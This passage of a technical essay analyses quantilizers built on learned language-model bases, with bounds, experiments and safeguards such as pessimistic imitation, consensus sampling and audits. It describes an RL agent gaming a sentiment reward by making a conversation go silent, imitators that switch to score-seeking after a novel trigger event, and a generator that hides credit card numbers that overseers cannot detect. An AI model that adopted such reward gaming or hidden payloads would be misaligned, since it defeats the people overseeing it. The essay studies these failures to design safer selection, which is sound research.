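To bound the expected cost, the team also needs to know *C*, the largest possible hidden cost of a single output. The model's base cost is then at most *k* + *εC*. In the example of 1,000 reports, with *C* = 100 and *ε* = 0.02, this bound is 3 units instead of 1. If the model's scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best quantilizer's guarantee falls from 86 units to about 75, and imitation's falls from 49 to 47. With *ε* = 0.25, the guarantees are 28 and 24, so selection is barely worthwhile because it adds only 4 units.

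If hidden costs have no upper limit, there is no bound on the expected cost. A model could give probability *ε* to a disaster that no researcher would cause, and *k* would stay the same however bad the disaster was. Imitating researchers by sampling directly from the model loses its guarantee in the same way.

These limits assume that all the model's excess probability falls on flawed reports. Much of it may instead fall on reports with odd phrasing or an overused structure, which do little harm. A team can check this only for flaws it knows how to detect.

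### How far models are from people

The clearest measurements come from opinion surveys, where researchers know the human distribution. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had language models play respondents to 59 four-option questions about economics, then used another model to sort their free-text answers into the options. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with assistant versions of the same models that had been trained further.

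| System | Average total variation distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Three base models, playing respondents | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Their assistant versions, playing respondents | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Equal shares for all four options | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, estimating the percentages directly | 0.14 |

On this measure, the base models beat a baseline of equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They scored better on a measure that gives credit for landing near the right option. The assistant versions did worse because they kept giving similar answers, even at a setting meant to increase variety. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it only described the distribution, whereas a quantilizer has to draw from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a study mainly of GPT-4o, reports a gap between these two abilities.

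Sampling noise explains only a small part of these distances. In an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured an average distance of 0.561 between a Qwen model and people, compared with 0.098 between two matched groups of people.

Opinions about the economy are a rough guide to research reports at best. The model that sorted the answers made mistakes, which may have inflated the distances, and the survey dates from 2019, years before the models' training data ends. Base models do much better when their text is compared with human text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used MAUVE, a measure that sorts human and model text into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, close to the maximum, on Reddit posts and on messages people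 had sent to chatbots. But a flaw in one report in 1,000 would hardly affect such a score, particularly if flawed reports read like sound ones and fall into the same clusters.

Measuring *ε* for complete research reports may be impossible. Price and colleagues can efficiently estimate the distance between two language models when both models' next-token probabilities are available, but nobody can look up the probability that human researchers would choose a particular next word. If only finished documents are available, the number needed can grow exponentially with their length. For documents of just 100 binary symbols, the worst case requires on the order of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, documents.

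Having people continue any half-written report on request would help, but not enough. For 1,000-word reports with 20 plausible choices for each word, Price and colleagues' method would need roughly 50 billion human continuations to estimate the distance to within 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method needs at least tens of millions in the worst case, by the same rough calculation.

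### What ordinary training controls

A team that can't measure the distance can't rely on training to keep it small. Developers train a base model to give high probability to each next token in human text. This reduces KL(human‖model), the average over human outputs of the logarithm of *γ*(*x*)/*L*(*x*), which is large when the model gives too little probability to something people write. A quantilizer's safety depends on the inverse ratio, *L*(*x*)/*γ*(*x*), which is large when the model gives too much probability to something people rarely or never write. Training text contains no examples of what people never write, so the only penalty for giving it probability is that slightly less remains for everything else.

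Suppose a model matches human researchers perfectly, except that it lowers the probability of every human report by 0.1% and assigns the remaining 0.001 to a forged report that no researcher would write. Then KL(human‖model) is ln(1/0.999), or only about 0.001 nats, but KL(model‖human) is infinite. If the forgery gets the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer returns it 10% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer returns it every time.

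Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality. The trained system can have an arbitrarily small divergence from a model that fits human behaviour very well, yet have an infinite divergence from human behaviour itself.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance *ε* is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Guaranteeing *ε* ≤ 0.02 with this inequality requires a divergence of at most 0.0008 nats for the whole report. The divergence for a report is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a report of 5,000 tokens allows an average of only 0.00000016 nats per token. At 0.001 nats per token, the total would be 5 nats and the upper bound on *ε* would be above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

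Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a more encouraging result for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models. Their tests examine a passage of *k* tokens together with the text before it. Minimizing next-token loss can produce a model for which no test of limited size can distinguish the model's passages from human ones by more than *ε* on average. Nobody has to specify the tests in advance, so the result covers unknown flaws, as long as a small enough network could detect them.

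But selection still multiplies the error *ε* by 1/*q*. To add no more than 5 percentage points to the risk at *q* = 0.01, *ε* could be at most 0.0005. The model size that Cao and Vempala prove sufficient grows as 1/*ε*⁴, so reducing *ε* from 0.02 to 0.0005 makes it about 2.6 million times larger. A much smaller model may do as well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also covers only continuations of documents like those in the training data.

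Even error-free training data would not keep a model inside the human support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model trained on error-free text should still be expected to produce errors. To generate only true statements, the model would in effect have to tell true statements from plausible false ones, and it can't do this for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Those errors have zero probability in the training text, so the ratio of the model's probability to the human probability is infinite for them.

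Research contains many such facts, including citations, sample sizes and instrument settings. A model could avoid errors by repeating its training documents or always answering "I don't know", but neither would help with a new question. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

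### Exceptions that no data can rule out

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper suggests that the problem persists even with an ideal learner and unlimited human data. Their imitator considers every computer program that might describe how people act, gives shorter programs more weight, and shifts weight to the programs that predict people's actions well. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of learning that no real computer can carry out exactly. The argument runs as follows:

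1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Add an exception to the program: once the event happens, do whatever earns a nearly maximal score.
3. Until the event, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of human data counts against the exception.
4. If the exception makes the program Δ bits longer, the new version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
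5. Doing this for every program shows that when the event happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to pursuing the score, even if people would never do so.

An optimizer can imitate people until the event and then move all its probability onto the exception. This adds at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) of KL divergence, even if the optimizer pursues the score for the rest of its run. Δ is the combined length of a description of the event and the score and the instructions for finding high-scoring actions, and it does not grow with the length of the run.

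More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and some always remain, such as reaching step one trillion, which has a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If a nearly maximal score is dangerous, as they assume, the safe KL limit hardly rises as the imitator learns.

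They don't think total variation distance would be a better limit. If a system maximizes its score while staying within a fixed total variation distance of the base distribution, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely. This is true even if the base perfectly copies a trustworthy person, because the limit allows a small probability to move onto any action, including one the person would never take.

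Their proof also applies to quantilizers, because it gives a minimum probability for the exception. If the exception outscores everything else, a quantilizer that selects among whole runs returns it with probability at least 2^(−Δ)/*q*, or always if that figure exceeds 1. At *q* = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the exception is always returned only if Δ is at most 6.6 bits, which is less than one character of ordinary program text. At 100 bits, it guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻²⁸. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one mild selection is dangerous.

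With repeated selection, however, each choice at *q* = 0.01 can use up to 6.6 bits, so 16 choices can use more than 100 bits. A real model may also give the exception far more probability than the theorem's minimum.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model allows simple, unhuman behaviour, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student by writing the student's lines, while a reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was.

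Mixtral also served as the agent's base distribution. The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it was either too weak to restrain the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy or too strong for the agent to learn one. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the agent a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on its first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent used very few more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it used almost all of them in the same way but couldn't always keep the student silent.

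GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. In every pairing, it usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from Mixtral.

| Pairing | Share judged better | Share judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

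If an agent always shows a behaviour and its KL divergence from the base model is 10 nats, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral, the base model, makes silence more likely than it is in real conversations, and the agent found this discrepancy. But they didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way.

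They also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Silent turns stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is low.

The experiment is small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also tests only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but the experiment doesn't show that high-scoring behaviour is simple in general. The conference version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. Such a model might give silence a more realistic probability, but an agent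 built on it might also find subtler tricks.

### KL budgets and quantilizers

If a quantilizer selects among whole conversations, its KL divergence from the model is at most ln(1/*q*). At *q* = 0.01 that is 4.6 nats, well below both KL limits. The bound reaches 10 nats only when *q* is about one in 22,000, and 20 nats only when *q* is about one in 485 million. If silence makes up one in 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations, a 0.01-quantilizer returns it at most once in 220 conversations. The experiment is therefore evidence against fairly loose KL limits, but only weak evidence against mild quantilization.

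The comparison changes if the system selects at every step. Five choices at *q* = 0.01 can total 23 nats, while quantilizing each of 256 tokens at *q* = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth of the options each time, can total 27 nats.

All these figures measure how far the system moves from the model. Its divergence from human work has another part:

KL(system‖human) = KL(system‖model) + average of ln(*L*(*x*)/*γ*(*x*)) over the system's outputs.

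The choice of *q* limits only the first term on the right. If the selected reports are 1,000 times as likely under the model as they are among researchers, the second term adds 6.9 nats, so a 0.01-quantilizer can be 11.5 nats away from human work. That is the maximum distance for a quantilizer with a perfect base and *q* = 0.00001.

Assistant models are particularly poor bases for this reason. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared word pairs. If an assistant gives a stock answer 10% of the time and people would give it once in 10,000 times, the density ratio is 1,000 before any selection. Teams outside the leading companies may have little choice but to use assistant models, because those companies don't release the base versions of their best models.

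### New research questions

Research is a hard case for a learned base distribution because its questions are supposed to be new. The training data can't rule out that researchers would treat a newly invented method as an exception. For example, one program might predict that researchers always keep some test questions hidden, and another that they do so except when they evaluate the new method. Both fit the training data equally well. A sensible learner gives the second program much less weight because it is longer and arbitrary, but not zero weight, and a report that follows the second program would probably score better.

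In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the approach works only until people want an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that anyone who can tell what deserves a reward in a new situation can probably also tell what normal behaviour would be in that situation. A third disagrees, because people can recognise that a system has cured malaria even if they wouldn't have taken any of the steps it took.

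The reply is convincing for much of research. Researchers have held out test questions, repeated measurements and cited earlier work across thousands of methods, so a good model's training data contains strong evidence that they would do the same with a new method. Applying a standard test to a new language model, for example, is new only in a narrow sense. The evidence is much weaker when a project needs a kind of experiment that nobody has run, because the model has few human examples to learn from.

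Selection makes this worse if reviewers reward novelty. Suppose 98% of a model's reports cover familiar ground, where one in 1,000 is flawed, as in human work. The other 2% cover unfamiliar ground, where human researchers would still be careful but half of the model's reports are flawed. Overall, about 1.1% of the model's reports are flawed, so an audit of 100 random reports would probably find at most two flawed ones. If the unfamiliar reports all get the highest scores, a 0.02-quantilizer returns only those, and half of its outputs are flawed. With a human base distribution, at most 5% of its outputs would be flawed in expectation.

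## Ways to make a learned base trustworthy

A quantilizer with a learned base is no longer tied to human work wherever the model gives an output more probability than people do. One remedy is a model that gives each output at most its human probability and uses the remaining probability to defer to a person.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define an imitator of this kind. It starts with a list of possible models of the human demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and shifts weight towards the models that predict the demonstrator's actions well. It then chooses each action as follows:

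1. Rank the models by current weight and keep the plausible ones. A model is plausible if its weight is at least a small fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
3. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the human to choose.

Suppose three models of how researchers test a new method are still plausible. They assign probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60 to using fresh test questions, and 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40 to reusing old ones. The imitator uses fresh questions with probability 0.60, reuses old ones with probability 0.03, and asks a researcher with probability 0.37. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the models equally would average them and reuse old questions with probability 0.16.

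The same rule deals with programs that imitate people until some new event and then pursue the score. The list also includes the version that keeps imitating people after the event, and the imitator uses whichever probability is lower.

If the human's true policy is among the plausible models, the lowest probability that any of those models gives an action can't exceed the probability that the human would take it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − *α*/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. If *w* is one in a million and *α* is one in 100 million, the chance of ever dropping the true policy is at most 1%.

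### Transferring the quantilizer bound

Let *ν*(*x*) be the probability that the imitator produces the complete output *x* without asking for help, and let *Z* be the sum of *ν*(*x*) over all outputs. As long as the true policy stays plausible, *ν*(*x*) ≤ *γ*(*x*) for every output. Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this inequality to show that a KL limit measured from the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the human.

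The argument for quantilizers is just as short. If *Z* is at least *q*, take the highest-scoring outputs until their *ν*-probabilities add up to *q*, counting only part of the last one if necessary. Then return each with its share of *ν* divided by *q*:

*Q*(*x*) ≤ *ν*(*x*)/*q* ≤ *γ*(*x*)/*q*.

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most *k*/*q*, where *k* is the human base cost and not the model's.

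The fraction *q* has to be taken over all attempts, including those that ended in a request for help. If 1,000 attempts yield 600 finished reports and 400 requests, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 100 reports. Picking from the best 60, a tenth of the finished ones, would raise the limit from 10*k* to about 17*k*. If *Z* is less than *q*, the finished outputs have too little total probability to fill that fraction. The system can still draw from them, but the limit is then *k*/*Z*, even if it ignores the scores.

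### Long texts

The retained probability shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. An imitator that retains 99.9% of the probability at each of 10,000 tokens finishes without help only about 0.005% of the time (0.999^10,000). A team would have to accept either requests for help on nearly every text or a limit of about 22,000*k*. To keep *Z* at 0.1, the imitator would need to retain about 99.977% at each token.

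An imitator that retains 99.9% asks for help about ten times per text. If a person supplies only the next token each time, the bound breaks. Suppose researchers begin a sanity check at one token in 1,000, so that almost every text contains one, and one plausible model gives such checks zero probability. The imitator then never begins a check itself. It asks for help at one token in 1,000, and the person begins a check one time in 1,000 when asked. Only about 1% of texts now contain a check, and texts without one are about 22,000 times as common as in human work. To keep the bound tight, the person would have to write the whole text from the beginning.

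Short sequences of structured choices are much easier. If the system makes 20 choices from lists of possible experiments and retains 99% of the probability at each one, *Z* is 0.82, which is more than enough for a 0.1-quantilizer.

### How often the imitator asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer. If *θ* is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of *θ*³ over all future steps is finite. Requests may never stop entirely, but they can't continue at a steady rate.

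They also tried the imitator on a toy problem, recommending restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and the imitator's list held about half a million models of the demonstrator. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem's limit on the sum for this problem is about 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help predict how often a real system would ask for help.

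The proofs assume that the list contains the demonstrator's exact policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. No one can run the imitator with a realistic list either. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that how to approximate the method tractably was an open question, and that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained this way. They thought an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a step in the right direction. But they were reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the relevant possibilities.

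Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the weighted list by assuming that an action a human mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent then only has to measure how similar two situations are. They show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate of requests and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

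A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act on its own in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. This makes sense for routine research, but an agent studying a new kind of system would have to ask most of the time. These methods also don't keep each output's probability below the probability that a human would produce it, so the human bound doesn't carry over to a quantilizer that uses them.

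### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, work with a handful of actual models. They assume that at least *s* of them are safe, but nobody needs to know which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up its probability under all of them. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities)/(average of all the probabilities).

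With three models and *s* = 2, an output with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12 has an acceptance probability of 0.015/0.05, or 30%. The algorithm never accepts an output that only one of the three could produce. After *R* rejections, it returns nothing.

The chance of a flawed output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models, whatever the flaw is. A quantilizer can use the same idea by replacing *ν*(*x*) with the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. This average never exceeds the safe models' average, so if enough probability remains, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times the safe models' base cost. This bound is relative to the safe models, not human researchers, so users still need a reason to think that *s* of the models are safe.

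The safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm returns no output at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most 1% after 44. But Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of a text, as *Z* does for the pessimistic imitator. They suggest using the method for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly constrained answers, or having a small trusted model write the final text from short hints from larger ones.

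They tested the algorithm on three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no hidden numbers across 30 prompts, and once *R* reached 4, it returned an image for every prompt. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate reaches 12%. The test was also easy because the other two sources were the same model, so their distributions overlapped perfectly.

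*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling too often returns nothing, and proposes a version that always answers by returning one of the rejected candidates after *R* rejections. This adds a risk of at most (1 − *Z*)^*R*, which the proof treats as negligible. That may be true for short answers, but with *Z* at 0.005% and *R* at 100, more than 99% of answers would be rejected candidates. The guarantee is therefore lost in the cases where the original algorithm would have returned nothing.

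### When the models share a mistake

Comparing models can't remove a mistake that all of them make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

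According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Majority voting therefore does little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Pessimistic imitation can use this better than voting can, because a single dissenting model is enough to lower an answer's probability and trigger a request for help. But it requests help wherever the models disagree, including many cases where most of them are right.

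The remaining 1.6% of questions, on which every model was wrong, could still be a serious problem for a quantilizer. If all the models in an ensemble produce the same flaw in 1.6% of reports, and those reports get the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer returns a flawed report every time.

Challenging an answer that several models agree on exposes some of their shared mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), panels of medical models shown counter-evidence abandoned a wrong consensus 14% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. The difference is useful for deciding when to consult a doctor, but the panels still kept roughly three-quarters or more of their wrong answers.

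### Auditing the base or the selected outputs

A team can also leave the model as it is and measure how often it produces flawed outputs. If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no flaws, the team can have 95% confidence that the flaw rate is below about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would produce a flawless sample less than 5% of the time.

As in the earlier audit example, a 1% limit at *q* = 0.01 takes about 30,000 clean samples from the base. If the team audits selected outputs instead, about 300 clean samples are enough, because it doesn't have to divide by *q*.

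| *q* | Clean base samples needed for a 1% limit | Clean selected outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 300 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 300,000 | 300 |

The team still has to generate about 30,000 reports to get 300 from the top 1%, but it only has to read the 300. If a careful audit takes one working day per report, one person could audit the 300 in a little over a year, while all 30,000 would take about 120 years. However, an audit of all 30,000 remains valid for any score, whereas an audit of selected outputs has to start again whenever reviewers change their criteria.

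In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use checked outputs to decide how strongly to select. They start with a policy known to be safe enough and an optimized but untested one. They cap the density ratio between the two, then reweight the checked outputs to estimate how often the capped policy would fail. They raise the cap until this estimate, plus a safety margin, exceeds the risk the user will accept.

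For a quantilizer with *n* checked base outputs, the margin is about (1/*q*)/(*n* + 1/*q*). With 1,000 outputs, it is 1% at *q* = 0.1 and 9% at *q* = 0.01. If auditors could recognise the ten flawed reports in the running example and found only one in the top 100, the estimate for a 0.1-quantilizer would be about 2%, including the margin. The *p*/*q* rule gives 10%, because under that rule all ten could be in the top 100.

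In a synthetic version of a biomolecular design task, more than 80% of an uncapped model's proposals were soon infeasible. A moderate cap slightly improved the results, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. But Prinster and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average, over both the tasks and the draw of checked outputs, so it doesn't establish that any particular output is safe. It also includes an allowance for how much one sample can change the cap.

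All these audits require auditors who can recognise flaws. If they notice only half the flaws, they need 600 clean selected outputs instead of 300, and if they can't notice any, no number is enough. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir cite proofs that even a superintelligent overseer can't detect some messages hidden in text or images by inspection.

Quantilization helps most in such cases if the flaw is rare in human work. A team may have good evidence that it is rare even if readers can't see the flaw, because authors know things about their reports that readers don't. The team can watch researchers at work, survey them anonymously, or look at old work whose mistakes have since been discovered. Suppose the team finds that one in 10,000 human-written programs contains a deliberate security hole. A 0.01-quantilizer with the human base returns such a program at most 1% of the time, even if no auditor could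 detect the hole.

A learned base preserves that limit only if it is no more likely than people to write security holes. Auditors can't establish this by reading the model's programs, so the inequality behind the pessimistic imitator would be valuable. For flaws that auditors can see, checking 300 selected outputs is simpler and requires no assumption about how well the model imitates people.

### Recursive quantilization

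A more ambitious idea is to let the system help improve its own base. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a forum post, describes a quantilizer that selects among whole question-answering systems. People supply the first "safe" distribution over these systems and the first score for judging them. After each round, the procedure draws two systems from the resulting distribution. One proposes the score for the next round, and the other proposes the safe distribution. The process repeats until another round changes nothing.

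The first round follows people's feedback quite literally, while later systems can interpret it with a better understanding of what people meant. Because the two systems are drawn independently, neither judges itself, and each can catch the other's mistakes.

The post gives several reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point for this. Each round can multiply the risk by 1/*q*. If flaws carry over from one round to the next, a flaw with a base probability of one in a million could become certain after six rounds at *q* = 0.1. A laboratory would face a simpler form of the problem if it trained each new base on its quantilizer's selected reports.

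An early error can also cause later ones. If a round draws a system with poor judgement, using that system to score candidates may lead to another bad choice, which then helps define the round after that. Nothing in the procedure corrects the error. Finding a good system may also require a very small *q*, since many other systems could have equally coherent but wrong values. If those systems are more common in the safe distribution than good ones, the probability of catastrophe exceeds *q* and the bound is useless.

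One suggestion is to start from a system that already works and sample only small modifications of it, so that people need only assume that catastrophic modifications are rare. Another is to continue only if each round improves on the last, for example by halving the chance of catastrophe. If the first round carried a 1% risk, halving it each time would keep the total below 2% over any number of rounds. But the earlier systems have to estimate these risks, and one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

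A commenter on the post prefers a less ambitious design that falls back on a safe policy in any situation not on an approved list. People would lengthen the list as they gained confidence. If the list were too short, the system would fail to do some useful work, which people could notice and fix.
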